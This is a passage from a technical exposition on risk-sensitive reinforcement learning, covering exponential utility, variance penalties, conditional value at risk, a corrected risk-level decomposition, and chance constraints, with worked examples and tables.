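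The proof depends on how finely a trajectory can mix two steps. Suppose γ is 1/2 and three state–action pairs, called low, middle and high, have rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 under R₁. Repeating the middle step forever gives a return of 1.2. So does repeating the pattern "high, low, low, high", because (1 + 1/8)/(1 − 1/16) = 1.2. The two trajectories tie under R₁, so they must also tie under R₂. The middle reward under R₂ must therefore lie exactly 60 per cent of the way from low to high. The same argument fixes the reward of every other state–action pair, so R₂ is a rescaled and shifted copy of R₁.

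The argument works only if every possible middle reward has a suitable pattern of highs and lows. At γ = 1/2 the pattern is the reward's binary expansion, which for 0.6 is 0.10011001…, and a pattern also always exists for larger discount factors. Below 1/2, some rewards have none. Skalse and Abate prove the general case geometrically. The discounted counts of steps along a trajectory form a point in a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, and mixtures of two steps fill each of its edges.

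Skalse and Abate say it is unclear whether the theorem needs γ to be at least 0.5, but it does need some lower bound. At γ = 1/4, with rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after the current step are together worth at most 1/3. If the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, the first step on which two trajectories earn different rewards therefore decides which ranks higher. Changing the 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the ranking of all trajectories the same, yet the new rewards are not a rescaling of the old ones. A similar example exists for any γ below 1/3. This uncertainty matters little in practice, since most applications use a γ of 0.9 or more.

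The theorem rules out the four standard risk-averse utilities, except in the trivial case where every trajectory has the same return.

| Utility | Formula | Returns it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −e^(−αG), with α > 0 | Any |
| Power | G^(1−α)/(1 − α), with α > 0 and α ≠ 1 | Positive |
| Logarithmic | ln G | Positive |
| Quadratic | G − αG², with α > 0 | Up to 1/(2α), where it peaks |

Skalse and Abate give the exponential utility with the wrong sign. One version of their paper has 1 − e^(αc) and the published version has −e^(αc), both with α > 0. Both formulas decrease as c increases, so an agent maximising either would prefer less money to more. The error does not affect the result, because the corollary allows any nonzero α and so covers the correct formula.

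A more important limit is that the theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, including those that the transition function makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the rewards the agent has received so far. The designer can then set each step's reward to the utility that step adds, scaled up to cancel the discounting, and the new return can be any function of the original return. The single payment of $2,000,000 is the simplest case. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because writing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would be wrong in a different one. But a designer can also create the exception by adding the return so far to the state.

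### Why exponential utility is still easy to optimise

Exponential utility needs no such addition. If the agent has already earned c, and Z is the return still to come, then

e^(−β(c + Z)) = e^(−βc) × e^(−βZ),

where β > 0 measures risk aversion. Past earnings multiply the utility of every option by the same positive number, so they cannot change which option is best.

Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 3 with equal probability.

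| Earned so far | √G, certain payment | √G, gamble | −e^(−G), certain payment | −e^(−G), gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1.00** | 0.87 | **−0.37** | −0.52 |
| 1 | 1.41 | **1.50** | **−0.14** | −0.19 |

Under square-root utility, the agent should gamble only if the coin has already paid, so it has to remember the result. Under exponential utility with β = 1, the certain payment is better whether or not the coin has paid. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) describes this property of exponential utility using an agent that can quit at any time and collect the value of its position as a certain sum. The agent's decision never depends on what it has earned so far.

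Ronald Howard and James Matheson turned this property into an algorithm in 1972. Let Wₙ(s) be the lowest expected value of e^(−βG) that any policy can achieve from state s with n steps left. Minimising this quantity maximises utility, because utility is its negative. Then W₀(s) = 1 and

Wₙ(s) = the minimum over actions a of [e^(−β × reward for s, a) × expected Wₙ₋₁ of the next state].

This equation combines the reward with the expected future by multiplying, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation adds them. In the example with β = 1, the final choice contributes a factor of e^(−1) = 0.37 and the coin a factor of (1 + e^(−1))/2 = 0.68, so W is about 0.25. Converting W back into units of reward gives −ln(W)/β = 1.38, the certain return that the agent values equally, compared with a mean return of 1.5. The agent values the certain payment at 1 and the coin at 0.38.

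For small β, this certain return is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) uses this approximation to explain why the criterion is cautious. For the coin, the approximation gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The approximation is exact when the return is normally distributed, though the formula in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) omits the factor of 1/2.

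Marthe and colleagues ask which other functions of the return are as convenient to optimise, in problems with finitely many steps and no discounting. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state, it chooses the action whose return distribution scores best and passes that distribution back to the step before. They prove that the only continuous objectives for which this always gives an optimal policy are the mean and the exponential utilities, including risk-seeking ones. Objectives that rank distributions in the same order count as the same objective.

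1. Passing distributions back mixes those of the possible next states, so the objective must satisfy the independence axiom from earlier. With continuity, this makes it an expected utility.
2. Each step also adds a reward, so the preference between two distributions must survive adding the same certain amount c to both.
3. The utilities f(x) and f(x + c) then rank all gambles alike, which requires f(x + c) = A(c)f(x) + B(c), with A(c) positive. The only continuous increasing solutions are linear and exponential.

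The result is somewhat surprising because this algorithm keeps the entire distribution of the return at each state, as in distributional reinforcement learning. The extra information does not let the algorithm optimise any more objectives exactly, but it does help evaluate a fixed policy. Marthe and colleagues approximate each distribution by N equally likely values and prove that the error grows at most with the square of the number of steps. In their test with 70 steps, rewards of 0 or 1 and N = 1,000, the bound allows an average error of 2.45 on a return between 0 and 70, and the actual error was about half that.

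Other utilities become manageable if the state includes the return so far, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) note in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*. However, this increases the number of states. With 20 states, 100 steps and whole-number rewards between −10 and 10, the return can take up to 2,001 values, so the enlarged problem can have 20 × 2,001 = 40,020 states.

Discounting weakens the case for exponential utility because it makes the agent less risk-averse about later steps. The term e^(−β(r + γZ)) equals e^(−βr) × e^(−(βγ)Z), so the agent judges the next step with a risk aversion of βγ, the one after with βγ², and so on. Suppose it must choose at every step between a certain reward of 1 and an equal chance of 0 or 3. It refuses the gamble only while its risk aversion is above about 0.48. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, it refuses on the first seven steps and accepts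 on every later step, which few designers would want. Marthe and colleagues cite a 1987 method by Chung and Sobel that computes the optimal policy by changing the utility at each step, but that policy is not stationary. A designer could instead look for the best stationary policy, though *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) reports that no earlier tabular learning algorithm was known to find it.

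### Two quantities called variance

A variance penalty can penalise the variance of the whole return or of the rewards from step to step. Suppose an agent acts for ten steps without discounting and chooses a reward of 0 or 2 at each step.

| Policy | Variance of the step rewards | Return | Variance of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between 0 and 2 | 1 | Always 10 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 1 | 0 to 20 | 10 |
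| Toss a coin once and repeat that choice | 1 | 0 or 20 | 100 |

Jerzy Filar, Lodewijk Kallenberg and Huey-Miin Lee's *Variance-penalized Markov decision processes* (1989) penalises variability in the stream of rewards. This suits a power grid operator, who dislikes fluctuations even if they cancel out. It doesn't help an investor who cares about the final total, because it treats all three policies alike. The per-step variance depends only on the occupancy measure, and mixing policies never brings it below the weighted average of their variances. Some deterministic stationary policy is therefore always best, so a Markov reward can make that policy optimal, though it usually won't rank the other policies as the penalised objective does.

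For the variance of the return, Matthew Sobel published a formula in 1982, which *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) restates. It assumes a fixed policy and a reward that depends only on the state:

variance from s = γ² × [variance of v(s′) + expected variance from s′].

Here s′ is the next state and v(s′) is the expected return from there. The first term measures how much the expected return varies with the next state, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains once that state is known. The equations are linear, so a computer can solve them quickly for any given policy.

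Finding the policy with the best trade-off is much harder, because changing a later action changes the value function v and therefore the variance at every earlier step. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) avoids this by holding the mean fixed. Among policies with the same expected returns, minimising variance amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with discount factor γ².

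### What a variance penalty makes the agent do

In the earlier coin problem, the coin pays 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses whether to take a payment of 1. With a penalty of three times the variance, the four deterministic rules score as follows.

| Rule | Return if the coin pays 0 | Return if the coin pays 1 | Mean | Variance | Mean − 3 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite of the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
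| Always take | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Never take | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Do the same as the coin | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

As before, the best rule requires memory. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use almost the same problem to show how much memory can help. They require the variance to be 0 and let the agent quit at the start with nothing. An agent that cannot remember the first payment has to quit, while one that can remember it always earns 1. They also prove that remembering the time and the return so far is enough if the agent may randomise.

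Under a variance penalty with weight above 2, the best rule gives up a payment after good luck. The rule "always take" earns at least as much whichever way the coin falls, and more when the coin pays 1, so every increasing utility function ranks it higher.

The reason is that the variance is the smallest possible average squared distance from a fixed number m. With a penalty of weight w, this gives

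mean − w × variance = the maximum over m of E[G − w(G − m)²].

The best policy therefore also maximises a quadratic utility, with m equal to the policy's own mean. That utility peaks at a return of m + 1/(2w) and falls for larger returns. In the coin problem, m is 1 and w is 3, so the peak is at about 1.17 and a return of 2 is far past it. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (2022) finds more generally that once the agent has accumulated enough reward, an optimal policy has to minimise the expected reward still to come.

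Penalising only outcomes below the mean does not solve the problem, because a very good outcome raises the mean and leaves the other outcomes further below it. In the coin problem, "always take" has a downside variance of 0.125, so a weight above 4 still makes the agent refuse the payment. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) shows that for every positive weight, there are problems in which this penalty makes the agent minimise expected reward. The best policy may also have to randomise, which the ordinary variance penalty never requires. With a weight of at most 1/2, a penalty on the average absolute distance from the mean never discourages better outcomes, because raising one outcome increases that distance by less than twice as much as it increases the mean.

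Whether discarding reward is a mistake depends on what the reward measures. If it measures money, the agent is wasting money to make its results steadier. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also describe a machine that coats components, where the manufacturer wants as much material as possible on each one but wants the components to be alike. In that case, it is sensible to stop early on a component that already has a thick coat.

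The agent would abandon this plan if it reconsidered after the coin flip. Suppose the coin pays 1 and the agent applies the same criterion again, counting what it has already earned. Taking the payment guarantees a return of 2, and leaving it guarantees 1. Neither option has any variance, so the agent takes the payment despite having planned to leave it. If the coin pays 0, the agent takes the payment as planned. An agent that reconsiders therefore always takes the payment, which scores 0.75 from the starting point, compared with 1 for the original plan.

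This breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal when the agent reaches it. The principle fails here even though the agent remembers everything. Before the toss, refusing the payment makes the two possible returns more alike. After the toss, only one of them can still happen, so the agent no longer has a reason to refuse. The agent needs a way to commit to its plan, such as fixing the policy before the run starts.

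Expected utility does not have this problem, provided the agent applies the utility to the whole return and not only to the part still to come. With a curved utility, this may require the agent to remember the rewards it has already received. With square-root utility, the agent from the earlier table plans to gamble if the coin pays 1, and when that happens it still prefers to gamble.

### Computing and learning mean–variance policies

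Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has at least a given mean return and at most a given variance, and even whether any policy has zero variance. When rewards are small whole numbers, the return so far can be added to the state. The mean return and the mean squared return are then both linear in the occupancies, so a linear program can find the lowest variance for each fixed value of the mean.

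A limit on variance, unlike a penalty, can also make it useful to randomise between actions. In one example, the first action always pays 0 and the second pays a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1. If the variance may be at most 1/2, a deterministic policy must choose the first action and earns nothing. Choosing the second action with probability 0.29 just meets the limit and earns 0.29 on average.

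The formula with m suggests a two-level method. For a fixed m, the agent maximises an ordinary expected utility, and an outer search looks for the best m. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also uses two levels. The outer search has to be thorough, because repeatedly setting m to the current policy's mean and finding the best policy for that m can stop at a suboptimal policy. In the coin problem, starting from "always take" gives m = 1.5, for which "always take" is again the best policy, so the procedure stops at a score of 0.75. Starting from any m between 1/3 and 4/3 leads to the better rule.

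Methods that learn from trial runs have the same weakness. According to the 2025 paper, they converge slowly, find only local optima and need very large samples. A recent example is *Dynamic mean-variance portfolio selection with no-shorting constraints and unknown investment opportunity sets* (2026), which trains a trading policy without a model of the market. It first fits a value estimate to a batch of simulated runs. It then alternates between improving that estimate and adjusting the policy, records the average final wealth, and updates a multiplier.

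For exponential utility, Vivek Borkar's version of Q-learning changes only the quantity that the agent averages. After each step, with learning rate η, it sets

new e^(−βQ) = (1 − η) × old e^(−βQ) + η × e^(−β(reward + best Q in the next state)).

Borkar proved that the method converges, but it needs many runs when risk aversion is strong, because a few bad runs dominate the average. If returns are normally distributed, estimating the average of e^(−βG) from independent runs with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 170 runs when β times the standard deviation of the return is 1, about 5,400 when it is 2, and about 810,000 when it is 3.

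## Optimising the worst outcomes with conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return. A variance penalty counts unusually good runs as risk, so it can make an agent refuse a free payment. By contrast, raising the return of some runs never lowers CVaR.

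### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the return at the edge of that worst share. If the VaR at 0.05 is 20, the worst 5 per cent of runs return 20 or less, but VaR doesn't measure how much less. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) gives an example in which one action has a certain cost of 0.5 and another costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, any cost from 0 to 2 separates the better half of the gamble's outcomes from the worse half. VaR is usually defined as the lowest cost in that range, so the gamble's VaR is 0 and minimising VaR selects the gamble. Its CVaR is 2, the average over the worse half, so minimising CVaR selects the certain cost.

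Conventions differ between papers. Bäuerle and Ott minimise costs, call CVaR "average value at risk" and use a level τ equal to 1 − α.

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula for CVaR that makes it much easier to optimise. Writing G for the return,

CVaR at α = the maximum over b of { b − E[max(b − G, 0)]/α }.

The term max(b − G, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which a run's return falls below the threshold b. Raising b by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and to the shortfall of every run below b. The larger shortfalls lower the total by that amount times the share of runs below b, divided by α. Raising b therefore increases the total until that share reaches α, so the best b is the VaR. For returns of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, b = 1 gives 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which matches the value found earlier by averaging the worst half.

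### Fixing the threshold

The designer can maximise over policies and over b in either order. Bäuerle and Ott use this to turn the problem into ordinary ones.

1. Fix b.
2. Add the remaining threshold to the state. It starts at b and becomes (b − r)/γ after a reward of r, so it carries the same information as the return so far.
3. Work backwards from the last step to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall. The agent pays nothing until the end, when it pays whatever is left of the threshold, scaled for discounting.
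4. Put the expected shortfall into the formula and repeat for other values of b. The best b and its policy solve the original problem.

Suppose α is 0.5 and a coin flip pays 0 or 10. The agent then chooses between a certain 2 and a gamble that pays 0 or 6 with equal probability. The table shows what happens after the coin flip pays 0. The last column also includes the runs in which it pays 10.

| b | Shortfall, certain 2 | Shortfall, gamble | Better choice | Value of the formula |
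|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Either | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Certain 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Either | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | Gamble | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | Gamble | 3 |
| 16 | 14 | 13 | Gamble | 0 |

The best plan is to gamble after a 0, which gives a CVaR of 3. The worst half of the runs are those in which the coin pays 0, and they end with 0 or 6, averaging 3.

The search over b has to be thorough because the value stays at 2 between b = 2 and b = 4, and a search that stopped when the value stopped rising would give the wrong plan. Bäuerle and Ott warn that this function generally lacks the single-peaked shape that makes such searches safe. But the value never rises faster than b, so a grid of thresholds one unit apart comes within one unit of the best CVaR. If there are finitely many possible returns, checking each of them is enough.

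The search also needs only one backward pass over a full table. The remaining threshold is part of the state, so that pass gives the smallest expected shortfall for every b. The level α enters only in step 4, so the same table can be used for every α. At α = 0.25, for example, b = 6 scores 6 − 1.5/0.25 = 0 and b = 2 scores 2, so the agent should take the certain payment.

Bäuerle and Ott apply the method to a gambler who starts with 5 and plays five games, winning each with probability 0.8. The gambler can stake any whole amount of the money he has. At α = 0.877, the best policy is to stake everything every time, which leaves him with either 160 or nothing. At α = 0.025, the best policy is never to bet. At α = 0.7155, it is to bet cautiously. Over the worst 71.55 per cent of simulated runs, this averages 16.7, compared with 9.1 for staking everything and 5 for never betting.

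With b fixed, the agent maximises the expected value of a concave utility that rises up to b and is flat above it. Randomising between two actions only averages their expected shortfalls, so it cannot do better than the better of the two. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this argument to search only deterministic policies on the larger state. CVaR is easier than a constrained problem in this respect, because a limit on an average can make randomising necessary.

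### Static and nested risk

Suppose the agent measures CVaR again after the coin has paid 0, still at α = 0.5. The certain payment has a CVaR of 2, while the gamble has a CVaR of 0, its result in the worse half of cases. The agent therefore takes the certain payment and abandons its plan.

At the start, every run in which the coin pays 0 belongs to the worst half, so only the average over those runs counts, and the gamble has the higher average. If the agent recalculates conditional value at risk after the coin has paid 0, it counts only the worse half of those runs, which is the worst quarter of all the original runs.

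Static risk applies CVaR once, to the whole return. Nested risk applies it at every step and passes the result backwards:

v(s) = the maximum over actions of CVaR at α of [reward + γ × v(next state)].

| Choice after the coin pays 0 | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gamble | 3 | 0 |

*Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) develops the nested approach and gives versions of value iteration and policy iteration for it. *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives conditions under which a measure of risk over time takes this recursive form. Some papers say "dynamic" instead of "nested", including *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), which covers route planning for planetary rovers.

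Static risk suits an owner who will judge the run by its total, such as an investor with a target for the end of the year. The number also has a plain meaning, the average over the worst 5 per cent of runs. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, give it a second one. CVaR at α is the lowest expected return that an adversary can cause by changing the transition probabilities, provided that no trajectory becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. A static CVaR of 3 at α = 0.5 therefore guarantees an average of at least 3 even if the simulator made every bad run look half as likely as it really is. (The adversary has to be able to react to the whole history. The formula in the paper lets it see only the current state, which is not always enough.)

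Under nested risk, the adversary gets a new budget at every step. Suppose an agent tosses ten fair coins, one per step, and each gives a reward of 0 or 1. At α = 0.5, the static CVaR of the total is about 3.8. The nested CVaR is 0 because the worse half of each toss is a 0, even though all ten tosses give 0 in only one run out of 1,024. Chow and colleagues call nested risk very conservative for this reason. The result also depends on how the designer divides time into steps, since the nested CVaR is also about 3.8 if all ten coins are tossed in a single step.

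Nested risk is attractive because the agent never wants to abandon its plan. An ordinary backward pass over the original states also finds the policy, with no memory of past rewards. Bäuerle and Ott also report a principle from Alexander Shapiro, that a decision should not depend on scenarios that the agent already knows cannot happen. Static CVaR violates this principle, since the agent gambles after a 0 only because the coin might have paid 10. If the coin could only have paid 0, the best choice from the start would have been the certain 2.

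Bäuerle and Ott answer that the agent can keep the threshold b fixed instead of the level α. An agent that sets b = 6 at the start and keeps it will still choose to gamble after a 0, because it is maximising a fixed utility of the whole return. This works well when the agent can commit to b, but it doesn't help if someone with the same α takes over halfway through and makes a new decision, as a patient might at each visit to a doctor. Nested risk fits that situation better, since each decision has to be acceptable to whoever makes it at the time.

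Another weakness of static CVaR is that it does not penalise waste after good luck. If the coin pays 10, the agent could throw away 4 and the CVaR would still be 3. Bäuerle and Ott give an example in which a plan that wastes money in the good half of cases is still optimal. A designer can avoid this by using the mean to break ties or by maximising a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR.

### The risk-level method and its correction

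Adding the return so far to the state makes the state space large, and for years many researchers considered the approach impractical. Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level instead, which a small grid of values can cover because it lies between 0 and 1. They claimed that their method had error bounds relative to the true optimum and found the best policy for every starting risk level at once. They tested it on a path-planning grid with thousands of states.

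The starting point is a correct result by Pflug and Pichler about a fixed policy. Let y(s′) be the share of the runs through next state s′ that belong to the overall worst α. Then

CVaR at α = the minimum over y of Σ P(s′) × [y(s′)/α] × (CVaR at level y(s′) of the return through s′),

where the levels y(s′) lie between 0 and 1 and average to α, weighted by the probabilities P(s′). In the coin example with the gambling plan, the minimum puts y at 1 after a 0 and at 0 after a 10. The CVaR is therefore the plain average after a 0, which is 3.

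Chow and colleagues optimise by letting the agent choose, inside this minimum, the best action for each state and risk level. This gives the right answer in the coin example, but Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, found a small decision problem where it fails.

In this example, α = 0.5, and the run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent can take a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The risk level is y in state 1 and 1 − y in state 2.

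| y | Safe action | Gamble | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Minimum over all y | 0 | −14 | 4 |

The safe action has a CVaR of 0 and the gamble has −14, so the best attainable value is 0. The method returns 4, the minimum of the last column. This value is calculated as if the agent could see y before acting, then play safe when y is low and gamble when y is high. But y depends on the action. If the agent plays safe, all the runs through state 1 end up in the worst half, so y is 1 and the value is 0. The method swaps the order of the maximum over policies and the minimum over risk levels, which can change the result, and a finer grid of risk levels does not fix this.

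Hau and colleagues find the same mistake in several later papers that built on the method, and note that it affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, examine the cause in more depth. They prove that the method never computes a value below a policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The two values are equal if and only if some assignment of risk levels to all histories fits both the true worst runs and the actions the policy takes at those levels.

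Godbout and Durand study a version of the example with three actions in state 1, where the method gets the action wrong as well as the value. At α = 0.5 it picks the second action, but the third is best for every α from 0.375 up to 0.6875. The second is best below that range and the first above it. Starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a risk level of 0.5 in state 1, and each requires a different action there. No policy that depends only on the state and the risk level can be optimal for all three starting levels.

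They advise training a separate policy for each target level, as with methods that track the return so far. This is sensible for neural networks trained with one threshold, but unnecessary with a full table. Bäuerle and Ott's shortfalls do not depend on α, so the older method already offers what made the newer one attractive.

Three results still hold after the correction. The decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy, as long as the policy's actions do not depend on the hypothetical risk level. One can still find the best policy by adding the return so far to the state. A similar decomposition also works for VaR, even for optimisation. Here the agent itself divides its allowance of bad outcomes among the next states, so choosing the action and choosing the division are both maximisations, and their order does not matter.

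### Learning from the tail

When the transition function is unknown, the most common approach is to adjust the policy directly from sampled episodes. For each update, the agent runs N episodes and keeps the αN with the lowest returns. It then makes the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below the estimated VaR. With 1,000 episodes and α = 0.05, only 50 affect the update.

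Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, show that discarding the other 950 episodes can stop learning as well as slow it. They call this problem blindness to success. If many episodes share the lowest return, every episode in the tail has a return equal to the VaR, so its distance below the VaR is 0 and the policy does not change. The agent discards the better episodes, so it never learns from them. They prove that if a quarter of episodes share the lowest return, α is 0.05 and each update uses 400 episodes, the chance that the policy changes at any point in a million updates is below one in ten million.

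The main example is a maze with a short path and a long one. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. In 20 per cent of episodes, a guard on the short path takes an average of 32 points. This averages only 6.4 points across all episodes on that path, so the short path has the better mean. But in the worst 5 per cent of those episodes, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the long path has the better CVaR. During training, the standard method took the long path in up to half of all episodes. None of those episodes was among the worst 5 per cent, so the agent never learned to prefer the long path. In most updates, all the worst episodes were ones in which the agent wandered until it had lost 32 points.

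Greenberg and colleagues combine two remedies. The first starts training at α = 1 and gradually lowers it to the target, so that the agent learns from successful episodes early on. The second samples difficult conditions more often, such as a guard who is present more frequently or charges a higher fee, and reweights the results to correct for the oversampling. In the maze, the agent needed both. It learned the short path when given only the gradual schedule, and still failed to learn from successful episodes when given only the extra difficult conditions.

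In a second test, a simulated car followed an erratic driver for 30 seconds. With α = 0.01, only four of the 400 episodes in each update were in the tail. The combined method reduced the average cost in the worst 1 per cent of runs by 28 per cent compared with the baselines, while the standard CVaR method did worse on that measure than an agent trained to maximise the mean. The sampling remedy requires some control over the training conditions. Greenberg and colleagues argue that teams often have this control outside simulators too, since a team collecting data for a self-driving car can choose which roads to drive on and at what hours.

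Other methods change the reward so that they can learn from every episode. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes several. Mead and colleagues introduced return capping in 2025. It rewards each step by the amount that step raises the return so far, ignoring any return above b. In the coin example with b = 6, a coin that pays 10 earns 6 and the rest of that run earns nothing. Gambling after a 0 then has an expected capped return of 4.5, compared with 4 for the certain payment, so an ordinary learner finds the right plan. Return capping needs a good estimate of b, which is the VaR of a policy the learner has not found yet. A 2024 method by Kim and Min instead predicts the probability that the current run will end in the tail and multiplies each reward by that probability.

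Luo and Delage's own method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α. They maximise a weighted sum of CVaR and that average. The two are equal for any given policy, so the weight changes how the agent learns but not its objective. VaR has a valid step-by-step equation, so the agent can learn the VaR part from all its data, including the successful runs. They report that this substantially improves on the standard method and consistently beats the alternatives in tasks where they could check whether the agent's behaviour was risk-averse. They restrict the search to policies that depend only on the current state, which are simpler to train, but the best policy for CVaR generally depends on the history too.

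Distributional methods learn the whole distribution of the return from each state, and many then pick the action whose future return has the best CVaR. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports Lim and Malik's result that such methods learn a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested risk. In the coin example, after a 0, the agent compares the remaining payments at α = 0.5 and takes the certain 2, which is wrong for static risk. Its earlier decisions do not optimise nested risk either, because it passes back the full distribution of returns instead of a nested CVaR. This agrees with Marthe and colleagues' proof that passing distributions backwards is reliable only for the mean and exponential utilities.

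### Estimating the CVaR of a finished policy

Once the policy is fixed, the simplest estimate comes from running it n times and averaging the lowest αn returns. For the standard error, set b to the estimated VaR and compute the shortfall of every run, which is 0 for runs above b. Then

standard error ≈ (standard deviation of the shortfalls) / (α√n).

This calculation should include the runs above b because the number of runs that land in the tail depends partly on chance. Error in b has little effect in large samples because the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is flat at its maximum.

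If returns are normally distributed, estimating CVaR at α = 0.05 as precisely as the mean takes about 6 times as many runs, and at α = 0.01 about 21 times as many. Long tails make CVaR harder to estimate. In the maze, 1,000 runs along the short path would give an estimate of 6.4 for the average guard payment, with a standard error of 0.6, and an estimate of 76 for the average over the worst 5 per cent, with a standard error of about 6.

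Bäuerle and Ott estimated the CVaR of their gambling policies from 100,000 runs each, without giving error bounds. Their estimate for the policy that stakes everything is easy to check. This policy ends with 160 with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328, and otherwise with nothing, so its CVaR at α = 0.877 is 37.3. Their estimate was 36.9, and the formula above gives a standard error of 0.27, so chance could easily explain the difference.

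Small samples also make a policy look safer than it is. With 20 runs and α = 0.05, the estimate is the lowest return. If returns are normally distributed, the lowest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, while the true CVaR is 2.06 below. Choosing the policy with the best estimate from many adds to this bias, so the final estimate needs fresh runs. Greenberg and colleagues chose each policy by its score on validation runs and reported separate test results.

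The standard error does not account for disasters missing from the sample. An event that reduces the return by 10,000 and happens once in 10,000 runs lowers the CVaR at α = 0.05 by about 20, but a sample of 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If the designer knows the lowest and highest possible returns, a standard bound on sampling error gives a guarantee that covers such events. With this bound, it takes about six million runs at α = 0.05 to be 95 per cent sure that the estimate is too high by no more than 1 per cent of the range of possible returns.

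## Setting and checking a limit on the probability of failure

CVaR measures how bad the worst runs are, but many safety requirements concern only how often a run goes wrong. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) describes how NASA applied such requirements to the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. To decide whether to correct each rover's course before it entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators checked that the probability of a safe landing was above 91 per cent for Spirit and 96 per cent for Opportunity.

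Limiting expected cost is a common but mistaken way to limit the probability of failure, because policies with the same expected cost can fail with different probabilities. A policy that costs 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise meets a limit of 10 on expected cost, and so does a policy that always costs 10. If a cost of 100 bankrupts the owner, the first policy does so in one run out of ten and the second never does.

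Markov's inequality lets us limit the probability of failure by limiting expected cost. If a cost is never negative, the probability that it reaches b is at most the expected cost divided by b. Keeping the expected cost below 1 therefore keeps the probability of reaching 100 below 1 per cent. This bound is very loose, since it rules out a policy that always costs 10 and so never reaches 100. A limit on CVaR is usually tighter. If the worst 1 per cent of runs cost less than 100 on average, fewer than 1 per cent of runs can reach 100.

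### What the state has to record

The designer imposes the limit exactly by treating the probability of failure as the expected value of a number that is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The agent can use that number only if its state records enough about the past to determine whether the run has failed.

| Requirement | Add to the state | What remains to solve | What discounting does | Can randomising help? |
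|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | Nothing | Ordinary MDP | No harm | No |
| Rarely enter a bad state | Flag for first entry | Constrained MDP | Late entries count for less | Yes |
| Total cost never above a budget | Budget left | Ordinary MDP | Late costs count for less | No |
| Total cost rarely above a budget | Budget left | Constrained MDP | Late costs count for less | Yes |
| Highest chance of reaching a target return | Return so far | Ordinary MDP | Late rewards count for less | No |
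| Highest mean return, with a minimum chance of reaching the target | Return so far | Constrained MDP | Late rewards count for less | Yes |
| Running total rarely above the budget at any moment | Budget left and a flag | Constrained MDP | Both late costs and late failures count for less | Yes |

"Ordinary MDP" means that a single Markov reward on the larger state is enough. If the run has a fixed length, the state must also include the time.

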